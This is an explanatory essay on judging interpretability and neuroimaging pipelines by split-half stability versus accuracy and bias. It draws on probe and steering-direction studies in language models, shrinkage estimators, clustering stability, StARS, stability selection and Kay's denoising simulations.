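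The direction of a support vector machine, a related classifier, reaches the difference of means sooner as the penalty grows. According to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017), the two are exactly equal once the penalty is strong enough, if the classes are balanced.

By contrast, as the penalty approaches zero, the direction of a probe that can separate the classes perfectly tends toward the one that leaves the widest gap between them, as *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) notes. That direction depends only on the examples at the edges of the gap.

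The difference between probe directions and mean differences varies in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two in Llama and Qwen. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more.

**What the penalty does to stability.** Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula for probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth, by ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty). They describe the activations by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations vary without correlation. The probe's weight on each component is

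weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where *n* is the number of examples. Even a component that has nothing to do with the target will have a small covariance with it in any sample, by chance. Without a penalty, the probe divides that covariance by the component's variance, and if the variance is tiny the weight is huge.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and each half of the data has 400 examples. A useful component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so it gets a weight of 0.5. An irrelevant component with a variance of 0.0001 typically has a chance covariance of about ±0.0005 with the target, so it gets a weight of about ±5. The irrelevant component dominates the probe, and the sign of its weight is random in each half. With λ/n = 1, the useful weight falls to 0.25 and the irrelevant one to about ±0.0005, so the two halves give nearly the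 same direction.

This selective shrinkage is why a penalty usually helps. But when λ is very large, the weights become nearly proportional to the components' covariances with the target, and chance covariances are largest for the components that vary most. In the layer of Llama-2-7B that Emneby and colleagues studied, the top component has a variance of 25,570. With their 8,000 examples and a target variance of 1, its chance covariance would typically be about 1.8. The direction of the penalised probe that worked best in their interventions has a variance of 3.83, so its covariance with the target can't exceed 1.96. A very heavy penalty can therefore let noise back in through the high-variance components, so stability need not keep rising with λ.

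In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured stability by building each direction 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the data each time, and averaging the cosine similarity between runs, ignoring sign. Any two runs share most of their examples, so the values are higher than they would be for separate halves. Choosing the penalty by accuracy on validation data gave a median stability of 0.90 across 18 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.81 for a fixed penalty. It also raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across a larger set of 36 combinations. The difference of means was even more stable when averaged over layers, but its accuracy was about 7 points below that of the tuned probes, so an analyst who ranked the methods by stability alone would have chosen the less accurate one.

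Whether the result is better depends on whether it is used to detect a concept or to change it. The best direction for detecting a concept is generally not the direction along which the concept varies. Suppose one activation carries a concept plus some noise, and a second carries only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, which leaves only the concept, so it puts a large weight on an activation that is unrelated to the concept. Changing the concept requires pushing only the first activation, which is the direction in which the class means differ.

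Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models. They built a series of directions ranging from one fully adjusted for the spread within each class to the plain difference of means, and tested each for both detecting and steering truthfulness and sentiment. To compare steering fairly, they set the steering strength for each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

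Detection worked best with a moderate adjustment, which scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best with a direction closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best setting for detection gave a direction with only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better than the difference of means, but this gain shrank or disappeared in a control that used the same texts for detection and steering.

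Emneby and colleagues found a similar benefit from moderate shrinkage. They took the activations for one person's name, replaced the component along a probe's direction with the same component from another person's name, and checked whether Llama's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The error was 13.7 with an unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalty it was 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained for this purpose. Larger penalties turned the probe away from that trained direction again.

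Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the steering vector that, when added to negative examples, brings them closest on average to their positive counterparts. In their tests on seven behaviours, it also gave higher multiple-choice accuracy than a vector from a classifier. But it was harmful on questions where the target answer was already the model's most likely answer. For refusal, it lowered the average probability of that answer by 33.5 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it by 2.6.

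No single direction is best for every use, but split-half agreement gives each direction one score regardless of what the analyst plans to do with it. Accuracy doesn't always show which penalty setting to choose either. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), varying the setting by a factor of 10,000 changed a hallucination probe's accuracy score by at most 0.8%.

### When shrinkage lowers the error

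Shrinkage is often a good idea. In the first table above, multiplying by 0.5 cut the error in half. The best factor depends on the size of the true effects, but an analyst who estimates many effects at once can get a good idea of their typical size from the data. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein used this to prove a surprising result. Take *p* noisy measurements of *p* different quantities, where *p* is at least three and the noise is normal with a known variance σ². Multiply them all by

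1 − (p − 2)σ² / (sum of the squared measurements)

The expected total squared error is then lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The running example has 1,000 heads, and their squared scores add up to about 2,000, so the factor is about 1 − 998/2,000 = 0.50. The total squared error falls from about 1,000 to about 500.

The guarantee applies to the total error across heads, not to the error for each head. For a head with a true effect of 3, the raw score has an expected squared error of 1. Halving the score reduces the variance to 0.25 but adds a squared bias of 2.25, which raises the expected squared error to 2.5. Shrinkage therefore worsens the estimates for heads with large effects, which matter most to researchers looking for a few important components among many unimportant ones.

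James and Stein's method uses one factor for everything, so it also leaves the ranking of the heads unchanged. Adaptive shrinkage uses more where the data are noisier. Mejia and colleagues replace each measurement by a weighted average of itself and the group mean, with

weight on the group mean = noise variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

Suppose the signal variance across heads is 9, the group mean is 0, and two heads each score 10. The first has a noise variance of 1, so the group mean gets a weight of 0.1 and the score becomes 9. The second has a noise variance of 27, so the weight is 0.75 and the score becomes 2.5. Shrinking every score by half, regardless of noise, would turn both into 5 and lose the information about which score is more reliable.

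Mejia and colleagues tested their method on simulated brain scans with four known regions, whose borders differed slightly from person to person. They shrank each person's measurements toward the group average and then divided the brain into regions. When they used two scans per person to estimate the noise, shrinkage reduced the median error of the measurements by 73 to 76%, depending on how they estimated the noise. The overlap between estimated and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.75 to 0.96.

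Each person had only one scan, so estimating the noise meant splitting it in two. Shorter scans are noisier, so most versions of the method overestimated the noise and shrank the estimates too much. In the parts of the brain where everyone had the same regions, these versions did best of all, but near the borders, where people differed, they did worse than no shrinkage.

In the earlier model, the group average is the pattern *T*. It describes individuals very well where they are alike but poorly where they differ. Similarly, if a pipeline shrank a head's score on one task toward its average over many tasks, the scores would become more stable but lose whatever is specific to that task. Split-half agreement rises whether the shrinkage makes the scores better or worse, so the analyst can't tell from a rise which has happened.

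Noise can also matter less than expected. De Rooij and colleagues simulated test scores that correlated only weakly with an outcome (0.20 or 0.25) and chose the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation. Lowering the test's reliability from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the prediction error, so an analyst would have gained almost nothing by rejecting the less reliable test.

### What the theory of clustering shows

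Statisticians have studied stability as a selection rule most thoroughly for clustering, where ground truth is also usually missing. The standard method, *K-means*, places *K* centres to minimise the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. The user has to choose *K*, and a popular rule is to cluster several samples of the data and pick the *K* whose results agree best.

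Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál showed in 2006 what this rule measures in large samples. They considered an ideal version of K-means that always finds the best possible placement of the centres. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, states the result in two parts:

- If a single placement is best for the whole population, the disagreement between two samples goes to zero as the samples grow.
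- If several placements tie for best, the disagreement stays above zero however large the samples are.

Agreement between halves does not show that the number of clusters is correct. Suppose the data form three clusters, two of them close together, and the user sets *K* = 2. The best solution merges the two close clusters, and every large sample gives that same solution, so the result is stable even though it is wrong. If the three clusters are instead at the corners of an equilateral triangle, there are three equally good ways to merge a pair, and two samples will give the same one only a third of the time. *K* = 2 is still wrong, but the result is now unstable, purely because the data are symmetric. Real data are rarely symmetric, so with enough data the ideal algorithm is stable for almost any *K*.

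Von Luxburg calls this reading "distressing" but thinks it is mostly an artefact of the ideal algorithm. Real K-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in a placement that small changes can't improve, though a larger change might. For two well-separated clusters on a line, theorists have proved that real K-means with suitable starting centres is stable for *K* = 2. For *K* = 3, it splits one cluster in about half of runs and the other in the rest. Instability can therefore show that *K* is too large. When *K* is too small, real K-means may be stable or unstable, depending on the data.

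Stability is somewhat informative even for the ideal algorithm, because the disagreement shrinks faster for some values of *K* than for others. The disagreement tends to be larger when a cluster boundary cuts through a dense region, where a small shift moves many points to the other side. Von Luxburg is cautiously optimistic about the rule when the data contain a few well-separated clusters.

Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, point out that most people now run K-means many times from carefully chosen starts and keep the best result, which brings it close to the ideal algorithm. With enough data, new samples then give almost the same clusters every time, whether or not *K* is right. Stability worked as a criterion partly because of the algorithm's failures, so better optimisation makes the criterion less effective.

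The large-sample result applies to any method that finds the global minimum of an objective, provided its answer converges as the data grow. Penalised logistic probes meet both conditions. Their loss has a single minimum for every λ above zero, so with enough data the two halves agree almost perfectly for every penalty, including absurd ones. Sparse autoencoders are different because training can reach many solutions.

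In the running example, 100 times as much data reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.01. The pipeline with k = 0 then has a correlation of 0.99 between halves and 0.995 with the true signal. The pipeline with k = 0.9 has correlations of 0.9999 and 0.11, respectively. The extra data makes the two pipelines almost equally stable but does not fix the second pipeline's low correlation with the true signal.

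### Errors that both halves share

Shrinkage is one of many errors that repeat in both halves. Suppose a pipeline doesn't shrink at all but adds the same error *B* to the scores in each half:

score = S + B + N

If all three parts are independent and have variance 1, the halves correlate with each other at 2/3 and with the true signal at 0.58. The fixed pattern with k = 0.5 gives the same numbers, so an analyst who sees only the agreement cannot distinguish a shared error from shrinkage, or either from a stronger signal. Unlimited data would remove *N* and raise the agreement to 1, but the correlation with the true signal would rise only to 0.71.

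*B* could come from a bug in the code that extracts activations, from labels that all follow the same mistaken rule, or from positive prompts that are all longer than the negative ones. Splitting the same prompts again at random, or drawing new prompts from the same source, does not remove any of these errors.

In an extreme case, Emneby and colleagues studied a small transformer that predicts sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. They fitted an unpenalised probe for the correct probabilities of those states, using every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by how often it occurs. This left no sampling noise, so repeating the fit would give the same probe. The probe read out the probabilities almost perfectly, but over 90% of its squared weight lay on a single direction in which the activations hardly vary (a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸).

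When Emneby and colleagues fitted the unpenalised probe on only part of the sequences, it still predicted the rest about ten times more accurately than the penalised probe that worked best in interventions. The relationship it used therefore carried over to new sequences, though they leave open where that relationship comes from. But steering the network with the unpenalised probe hardly changed the output.

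## Selection rules that stop uninformative answers from winning

An analyst who picks the most stable pipeline can end up with one that selects nothing, reports zero everywhere, or returns the same pattern whatever the data. Statisticians had this problem when choosing penalties for sparse models, as did brain-imaging researchers when choosing how to clean up scans. Both groups changed their selection criterion, and the new rules work fairly well against empty answers. However, fixed patterns usually still pass unless the rule also tests prediction.

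### A limit on instability

Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, estimate graphs of relationships, such as which genes interact. Two variables get an edge if they are still related after accounting for all the others. A strong penalty produces an empty graph and a weak one connects almost everything. The empty graph is perfectly stable, so StARS does not look for the most stable graph. It looks for the weakest penalty that keeps instability under a limit:

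1. Draw many random subsamples of the data. From *n* observations, each subsample takes about 10√*n*.
2. For each penalty, estimate a graph from every subsample.
3. For each pair of variables, find the fraction θ of graphs that contain the edge. Two graphs drawn at random disagree about that edge with probability 2θ(1 − θ).
4. Average this over all pairs of variables to get the instability.
5. Start with the empty graph and weaken the penalty, stopping before the instability first goes above 0.05.

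The word "first" in step 5 matters because very dense graphs also agree with each other, so instability falls again when the penalty is weak. Liu and colleagues call that stability an artefact. They replace the instability at each penalty with the highest value reached so far, which prevents the rule from selecting those dense graphs.

The rule is designed to select too many edges, on the reasoning that a later experiment can weed out a false edge but is unlikely to recover a missing one. In simulations with 100 variables and 400 observations, StARS found 87% of the true edges in one type of graph, and 64% of the edges it selected were true. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on most of the data and measures its error on the rest, found every true edge, but only 14% of the edges it selected were true. With 40 variables and 800 observations, BIC, an older criterion that penalizes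 each extra parameter, clearly outperformed StARS.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability that the selected graph contains all the true edges approaches 1 as the data grow. But the proof assumes that at some penalty the estimated graphs are stable and contain the true graph, and that they also contain it at every weaker penalty. The theorem therefore helps in choosing a penalty for a method that works, but not in testing whether it does.

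The same procedure could set the cutoff for a circuit. In the earlier example, 1,000 connections have scores that are half signal and half noise, and the analyst compares two halves of the data. Lowering the cutoff from a very high value, the analyst would reach the 0.05 limit at about 2.6, where each half keeps about 31 connections. But two random sets of 31 connections would disagree on only 6.0% of the 1,000, and two random sets of 25 would pass the test. Instability is averaged over all the connections, including those that neither half selects, so any small selection looks stable. A pipeline that always returns the same connections has an instability of zero and passes at every setting.

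*Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models* (Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz, 2016) made the test stricter by requiring small groups of connected variables, as well as single edges, to be stable. The stricter test recovered the true graphs more accurately.

In clustering, the trivially stable answer is to use too few clusters. Mourer and colleagues penalize this by clustering the data again inside each cluster. Their score, Stadion, is the stability of the whole clustering minus the average stability of these inner clusterings. If two of three real clusters have been merged, the merged one splits the same way every time, which lowers the score. They perturb the data with random noise instead of resampling it, because resampling a large enough dataset would make nearly everything look stable.

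### Correcting for the size of the selection

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, solve the problem of small selections by comparing the disagreement with what chance would produce. Suppose an analyst runs a pipeline *M* times on *d* features, and it selects *k* features on average. If a feature appears in a fraction *p* of the runs, the variance of its selection is M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p). The measure is

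stability = 1 − (average variance over all features) / ((k/d)(1 − k/d))

The denominator is the variance expected if each run chose its features at random, so random selection scores about 0 however many features are chosen. Identical selections score 1.

The corrected measure is 0.23 for the raw scores and 0.07 for the halved scores, so the pipeline that halves the scores now ranks lower. It ranked higher under the earlier measure because halving every score, while leaving the cutoff at 2, raised the agreement between the two halves of the data.

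Nogueira and colleagues checked 15 earlier stability measures against five properties they consider essential, including correction for chance, and found that none had all five. The Jaccard index lacked only the correction. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared measures that give partial credit when two runs select different but similar features, and found that leaving out the correction strongly changes the assessment. Partial credit would be useful for sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries can contain near-duplicates.

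The corrected measure is still undefined when every run selects nothing or everything. Nogueira and colleagues set these cases aside because a selection method should by definition select some features and leave out others, so an analyst comparing pipelines has to exclude them by hand. The measure also gives the top score to a pipeline that always selects the same features, because one of the five properties it was designed to satisfy is that stability reaches its maximum exactly when all the selections are identical.

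Nogueira and colleagues choose a penalty by considering both stability and fit to held-out data. They simulated 100 features, 50 of them relevant, and selected features with an L1-penalised classifier. When the relevant features were weakly correlated, the best-fitting penalty selected 14 irrelevant features and missed 19 relevant ones. A stronger penalty made the selection more stable with a negligible loss of fit. It selected no irrelevant features and missed 20 relevant ones. When the relevant features were highly correlated, the same approach cut the number of irrelevant features selected from 12 to 0 but still missed 39 of the 50 relevant ones.

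Adding an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across correlated features, largely solved this. With the researchers' preferred mix of penalties, stability could rise from 0.34 to 0.98 while the classification error stayed at 14%. The stable model selected all 50 relevant features in every run and irrelevant ones only rarely. Here the more stable model was also closer to the truth, which the researchers could check because they had decided which features were relevant when they built the data.

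### Counting how often each item returns

Stability can also be used to test individual items instead of whole pipelines. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) runs a selection method on about 100 random halves of the data and keeps the variables selected in at least a fraction π of those halves, with π usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If the method is run with several penalties, a variable needs to reach π at only one of them.

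The attraction is a bound on the number of false selections. If the method selects *q* of *p* variables on average from half the data, then

expected false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

The proof considers how often a variable is selected from both halves of a split. If the method does no worse than random guessing and treats all irrelevant variables alike, each irrelevant variable has a probability of at most q/p of being selected from one half, and at most (q/p)² of being selected from two disjoint halves. A variable selected from 90% of halves is missing from each half of a split 10% of the time, so it is selected from both at least 80% of the time. In general, a variable selected from a fraction π of halves is selected from both halves in at least 2π − 1 of splits. For an irrelevant variable, this share of splits averages at most (q/p)², so by Markov's inequality it reaches 2π − 1 with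 a probability of at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Adding this up over at most *p* irrelevant variables gives the bound. For 1,000 connections, 20 selected from each half and π = 0.9, the bound is 400/800, or half a false connection on average.

An empty result also satisfies the bound, but it is easy to recognize as uninformative. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data about vitamin production in a bacterium, with 4,088 genes and 115 samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, which removed any real connection between the shuffled genes and the vitamin. The Lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, selected 14 shuffled genes when they chose its penalty by cross-validation. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

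A pipeline that returns the same connections on every split violates the assumption that the method treats irrelevant variables alike. Suppose a pipeline always returns the 100 connections with the largest weights, and only 10 of the 1,000 connections matter. If one of those 10 is among the 100 returned, the pipeline does exactly as well as random guessing does on average. With π = 0.9, the bound is 12.5 false selections, but the pipeline makes 99.

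Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed this assumption by running the method on pairs of complementary halves of the data and bounding the number of selected variables that the original method would rarely select. This guarantee holds for any method because it doesn't depend on which variables are truly relevant, so a wrong variable that the method selects every time doesn't count as an error. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) also stresses that the success of stability selection depends on how well it ranks the features.

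Meinshausen and Bühlmann give an example in which shrinkage causes a stable error. The outcome is the sum of two uncorrelated variables plus noise. A third variable has no effect of its own but has a correlation of ρ with each of the first two. The Lasso's penalty shrinks the first two coefficients, which leaves a little of each variable's effect unexplained. The third variable is correlated with both unexplained effects, so its correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome is 2ρ times the threshold for inclusion. The Lasso therefore always includes it when ρ is above 0.5. Taking more halves of the data cannot help, because the same error occurs in each half.

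The remedy is to vary the method between runs by giving each variable a randomly chosen penalty. The two real variables are still selected almost every time, but the third is selected much less often, which reveals an error that varying only the data would have missed.

### Dividing by the size of the estimate

Lim and Yu (2013), in *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, start from the observation that a constant estimate never varies but is meaningless. They choose the penalty for the Lasso by fitting it to, say, ten overlapping parts of the data, each leaving out a different tenth. The variance of the ten sets of predictions is lowest when the penalty is so strong that all the predictions are close to zero. So they divide by the size of the average prediction:

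ES = (average squared distance of the predictions from their mean) / (squared size of the mean prediction)

A small ES means the estimate is large compared with its variation, much like a significant result in a statistical test against zero.

If a pipeline multiplies every estimate by *c*, the numerator and denominator are both multiplied by c², so shrinking every estimate no longer improves the score. But ES, like the correlation between halves, is the same for a good amount of uniform shrinkage as for far too much. A pipeline can also improve its ES by mixing in a fixed pattern. In the earlier model that mixes a pattern with the data in proportion k, the variance divided by the squared size of the pipeline's average output is (1 − k)²/((1 − k)² + k²), which falls from 1 at k = 0 to 0.5 at k = 0.5 and 0.01 at k = 0.9.

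Even without a fixed pattern, ES can dip by accident when the data contain no signal. Lim and Yu therefore combine it with prediction error. They first find the penalty with the lowest cross-validation error, then look for a local minimum of ES only among penalties at least that strong. If the data are pure noise, cross-validation will probably choose a model that predicts nothing, and so will the combined rule. Cross-validation sets only the minimum amount of shrinkage, so nothing except ES prevents the rule from shrinking too much.

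In simulations with 300 variables, ten of them relevant, the combined rule usually selected fewer irrelevant variables than cross-validation did. With independent variables and low noise, it selected an average of 24 variables, compared with 47 for cross-validation, but its prediction error was about 14% larger. When the variables were correlated, the two methods predicted about equally well.

A brain-imaging test is more persuasive because the selected features could be checked against their locations in the picture, which neither rule had used. Lim and Yu used about 10,000 image features to predict how small regions of one person's visual cortex responded to pictures. For the 100 most predictable regions, the combined rule kept 30 features on average and cross-validation kept 70, with almost equal accuracy on new pictures (correlations of 0.730 and 0.735). Each region should respond to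 only one part of the visual field. In the four regions Lim and Yu plotted, the features that both rules selected clustered in one part of the picture, while the extra features from cross-validation were scattered.

### Prediction and reproducibility in brain imaging

Before analysing a brain scan, researchers have to decide whether to correct for head movement, breathing, slow drift in the scanner and much else. Stephen Strother and colleagues developed a framework called NPAIRS for choosing among such pipelines without ground truth. It splits a scan into two halves and gives each pipeline two scores:

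- **Prediction (P):** train a classifier on one half to tell which task the person was doing, and apply it to the other half. P is the average probability it gives to the correct task.
- **Reproducibility (R):** make a map of brain activity from each half. R is the Pearson correlation between the two maps.

Plotting P against R places every pipeline in a square whose ideal corner is (1, 1). Churchill, Spring and colleagues (2015), in *An Automated, Adaptive Framework for Optimizing Preprocessing Pipelines in Task-Based Functional MRI*, describe two extremes. An analysis that ignores the data and always produces the same map has R = 1 but cannot predict the task. An analysis that uses only a few voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) closely tied to the task may predict almost perfectly, but noise will change which voxels it selects, so R is low. They recommend the pipeline closest to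 the ideal corner, at the smallest distance

D = √((1 − P)² + (1 − R)²)

They scanned 27 people doing three tasks and tried 1,536 pipelines on each scan for one type of analysis and 15,360 for another. Choosing each scan's pipeline by R alone gave more reproducible maps but poorer prediction. Choosing by P alone did the opposite, and D gave results in between. This pattern held for all three tasks and both types of analysis.

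Choosing among thousands of pipelines for each person might simply fit noise. The earlier *Optimizing Preprocessing and Analysis Pipelines for Single-Subject fMRI* (Churchill, Yourganov and colleagues, 2012) tested this on simulated scans and found that choosing per person produced no significantly greater bias than using one pipeline for everyone. In the 2015 study, 20 of the volunteers returned for another session, typically six months later. Compared with a standard pipeline, pipelines chosen separately for each scan gave maps that overlapped more between sessions and between people, and predicted behaviour better.

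A pipeline could score well on both measures and still be wrong if people move their heads in time with the task, because the movement leaves a trace that is reproducible and also predicts the task. Churchill and colleagues had to add a separate step to reject pipelines affected by this, which they could do because they already knew what head movement looks like in a scan.

### Reliable or predictive measures

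Brain-imaging researchers also disagree about how much reliability should matter when they study differences between people. Many have called for more reliable measures of the connections between brain regions, because noise limits how strongly any measure can correlate with behaviour. In a 2021 opinion article, *Beyond fingerprinting*, Emily Finn and Monica Rosenberg argued that researchers should judge these measures by how well they predict behaviour rather than pursue reliability for its own sake. Fingerprinting means recognising a person from their scans, which requires stable differences between people but not differences that matter for behaviour.

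Reliability matters because it limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. The limit is about 0.71 for a measure with a reliability of 0.5, and 0.95 for one with a reliability of 0.9. But if actual correlations with behaviour are around 0.3, they are far below both limits, and the less reliable measure may well be the better predictor. Churchill and colleagues note that a map can be highly reliable even when the strength of its activity is unrelated to performance, and that an unreliable map can contain a few regions whose activity tracks performance closely.

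Reliability across sessions is also the wrong target when the state being measured changes between sessions. A good measure of attention should give different values for a person who is alert on Monday and tired on Thursday. Finn and Rosenberg have the stronger case for such questions, as long as researchers can observe the behaviour they want to predict.

### Three pipelines ranked two ways

The following scores are invented. Three pipelines each produce a direction for refusal. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the directions a pipeline produces from two halves of the data. Accuracy is how often the direction correctly predicts whether the model refuses, measured on 200 other prompts, half of which the model refuses.

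| Pipeline | Stability | Accuracy | Rank by stability | D from raw accuracy | D from rescaled accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: nearly fixed pattern | 0.99 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| B: moderate penalty | 0.85 | 0.86 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| C: no penalty | 0.45 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Ranking by stability alone puts A first, although its predictions are barely more accurate than guessing. The NPAIRS distance, with accuracy in place of P and cosine similarity in place of R, puts B first. But it would still choose the uninformative A if C were the only alternative, because guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, halfway to a perfect score.

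The last column fixes this by doubling accuracy and subtracting 1, so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. C then ranks above A. NPAIRS also needs to account for chance, which is 0.5 for a choice between two tasks but only about 0.11 for a choice among nine.

Another joint rule, which avoids adding two different kinds of score, is to keep every pipeline whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best and choose the most stable of those. With 200 prompts, the standard error of C's accuracy is about 0.023, so a pipeline needs an accuracy of at least 0.857. B just passes and wins. With 2,000 prompts and the same accuracies, the standard error would be 0.007, so B would fail and C would win. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for stability. Whichever rule is used, the 200 prompts have influenced the choice, so a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy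 needs new prompts.

### Errors that survive a prediction test

Prediction error combines bias and variance into one number. Suppose two pipelines estimate the effect of an attention head with the same mean squared error of 20. The first has a variance of 16 and a squared bias of 4, and the second has a variance of 4 and a squared bias of 16. An analyst who uses stability to break the tie will pick the second, more biased pipeline. The same happens whenever two pipelines have equal squared error, because the one with less variance must have more bias. This choice does no harm if the analyst only wants good predictions, but it matters for a claim about the size of the effect. The neuroscientist Kendrick Kay advises screening methods for bias before comparing their variance. Screening for bias requires data with a known answer.

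Good prediction also doesn't show that the network uses the signal. The unpenalised probe that Emneby and colleagues fitted to a small transformer would have done well under any of the joint rules, but steering with it had almost no effect.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't close this gap. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for features of DNA and RNA sequences that predict biological outcomes. It checks whether each feature reappears in random subsamples, whether it is associated with the outcome, and whether the predictive model loses accuracy without it. The last check shows that the fitted model depends on the feature, but the cell may not use it. Similarly, a probe may depend on a direction that the network never uses, and testing this requires changing the network's activations and observing the effect on its behavior.

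## Simulations in which the true signal is known

Split-half agreement can't detect shrinkage because the analyst never sees the true effects. In a simulation, the analyst chooses the true effects, generates many noisy datasets from them and runs the pipeline on each one. The analyst can then estimate bias and variance separately.

Separating bias from noise takes many simulated datasets, because the error on a single one may come from either. In the earlier example, an attention head had a true effect of 10, and a pipeline that multiplied its estimates by 0.8 gave answers with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. If one simulated dataset gives 7, the analyst can't tell how much of the error is bias. The average of 10 answers has a standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3, so a bias of 2 could still be noise. With 100 datasets, the standard error falls to 0.4, and the same bias is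 easy to distinguish from noise.

### Three simulations from brain imaging

Kay (2022), in *The risk of bias in denoising methods*, used this procedure to compare ways of removing noise from brain data. Kay ran each method separately on every noisy copy of a known signal and scored the results on three measures:

- Bias is the distance between the average result and the truth, divided by the standard error of that average. Kay computed it for each data point and took the median.
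- Variance is the median standard error across data points, in the original units.
- Error is the average Pearson correlation between a single result and the truth.

Even an unbiased method gets a bias score above zero, because the average of a few noisy results never matches the truth exactly. With ten copies, its expected score is about 0.70.

Kay's anatomical simulation used a high-quality scan of one person's brain as the truth, with brightness values from 0 to about 1,400. Kay made ten copies, added random noise with a standard deviation of 300 to each, and tried three methods on them. Gaussian smoothing, which blends each point with its neighbours, reduced the variance but blurred the folds of the cortex, which introduced a large bias. Averaging each copy with a standard brain atlas reduced the variance somewhat but biased the result toward the atlas wherever the person's brain differed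 from it. Anisotropic smoothing, which blends points within a region but is designed to preserve the edges between regions, greatly reduced the variance with little or no bias. Its results correlated with the truth about as well as those of Gaussian smoothing, so the correlation did not distinguish a nearly unbiased method from a badly biased one.

**Response time courses.** After a brief stimulus, the signal in a brain scan rises, falls and dips below its starting level before recovering. Kay simulated a curve with a deep dip, added noise and compared two methods. Basis restriction rebuilds each noisy curve from three standard shapes, which Kay derived from a library of 20 typical responses. Parametric fitting adjusts the settings of a formula to fit the data.

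Basis restriction gave less variable results than parametric fitting, but parametric fitting matched the truth better. The three standard shapes are nearly flat at the time of the dip, so basis restriction missed most of it in every copy. An analyst who ranked the two methods by agreement between copies would have chosen the worse one. Basis restriction still correlated better with the truth than the raw data did, so an analyst who only checked for an improvement over the raw data would have approved it. But parametric fitting had an unusual advantage, because Kay had used the same formula to generate the true curve.

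**Tuning curves.** In the third simulation, the true signal was the responses of 10 simulated neurons to 50 conditions. Kay built these responses from four underlying curves, so the signal had four dimensions. Kay then made 30 noisy copies and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few patterns, or components, that explain most of the variation. Keeping fewer components lowered the variance and raised the bias.

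The correlation with the truth was highest with three components, although the truth had four. Dropping the fourth loses some signal but removes enough noise to make up for it. Even keeping four components produced noticeable bias, because noise distorts the patterns that PCA finds as well as the ones it discards. With six, the bias was no greater than with eight. Choosing the lowest variance therefore gives two components, the smallest setting Kay tried. Choosing the highest correlation with the truth gives three, and choosing the least variable setting without appreciable bias gives six, so none of these rules finds the true number. A simple moving average over three neighbouring conditions did better than any of the PCA settings, with low variance, no appreciable bias and the best match to the truth.

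### How to use the three measures

In a preprint of the paper, Kay ranked quantifying variance as good, quantifying error as better, and quantifying bias separately from both as best. Kay dropped the ranking in the published version and wrote that the three provide different information. In both versions, Kay suggests choosing a method by deciding what kind of data it must handle, finding the methods that are unbiased or nearly unbiased on such data, and picking the least variable of them.

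This rule would reject the pipeline that always reports zero, but an analyst using Kay's own bias measure would have to notice the problem separately. That measure divides by the standard error, which is zero when every result is the same, and Kay leaves such data points out. The division also makes the score depend on how much the results vary. Suppose two methods both miss the truth by 0.1 on average over ten copies. If their results have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05, their bias scores are about 1.6 and 6.3. Making more copies would raise both scores without changing the bias. The measure therefore shows how clearly the simulation has detected a bias, and an analyst who needs to know its size should also report the difference between the average result and the truth.

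Kay's error measure is a correlation, so uniform shrinkage doesn't affect it. A method that halved every value would score worse only on the bias measure. Kay acknowledges that mean squared error is technically more correct but uses correlation because it is easier to interpret.

Insisting on low bias can also mean rejecting a pipeline that reduces total error. In the example of 1,000 attention heads, halving every score halved the total squared error, yet Kay's rule would exclude that pipeline. Kay accepts that bias is sometimes harmless. In one of the tests, Kay used standard software to label the tissue types in a denoised scan, and the Gaussian-smoothed scan gave respectable labels despite its bias. The atlas method had fewer stray specks than the raw data but often got the shape of the tissue wrong. Kay's order of steps makes most sense when the size or shape of the signal is the finding,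 as in a claim that one head matters twice as much as another.

### A planted dictionary of features

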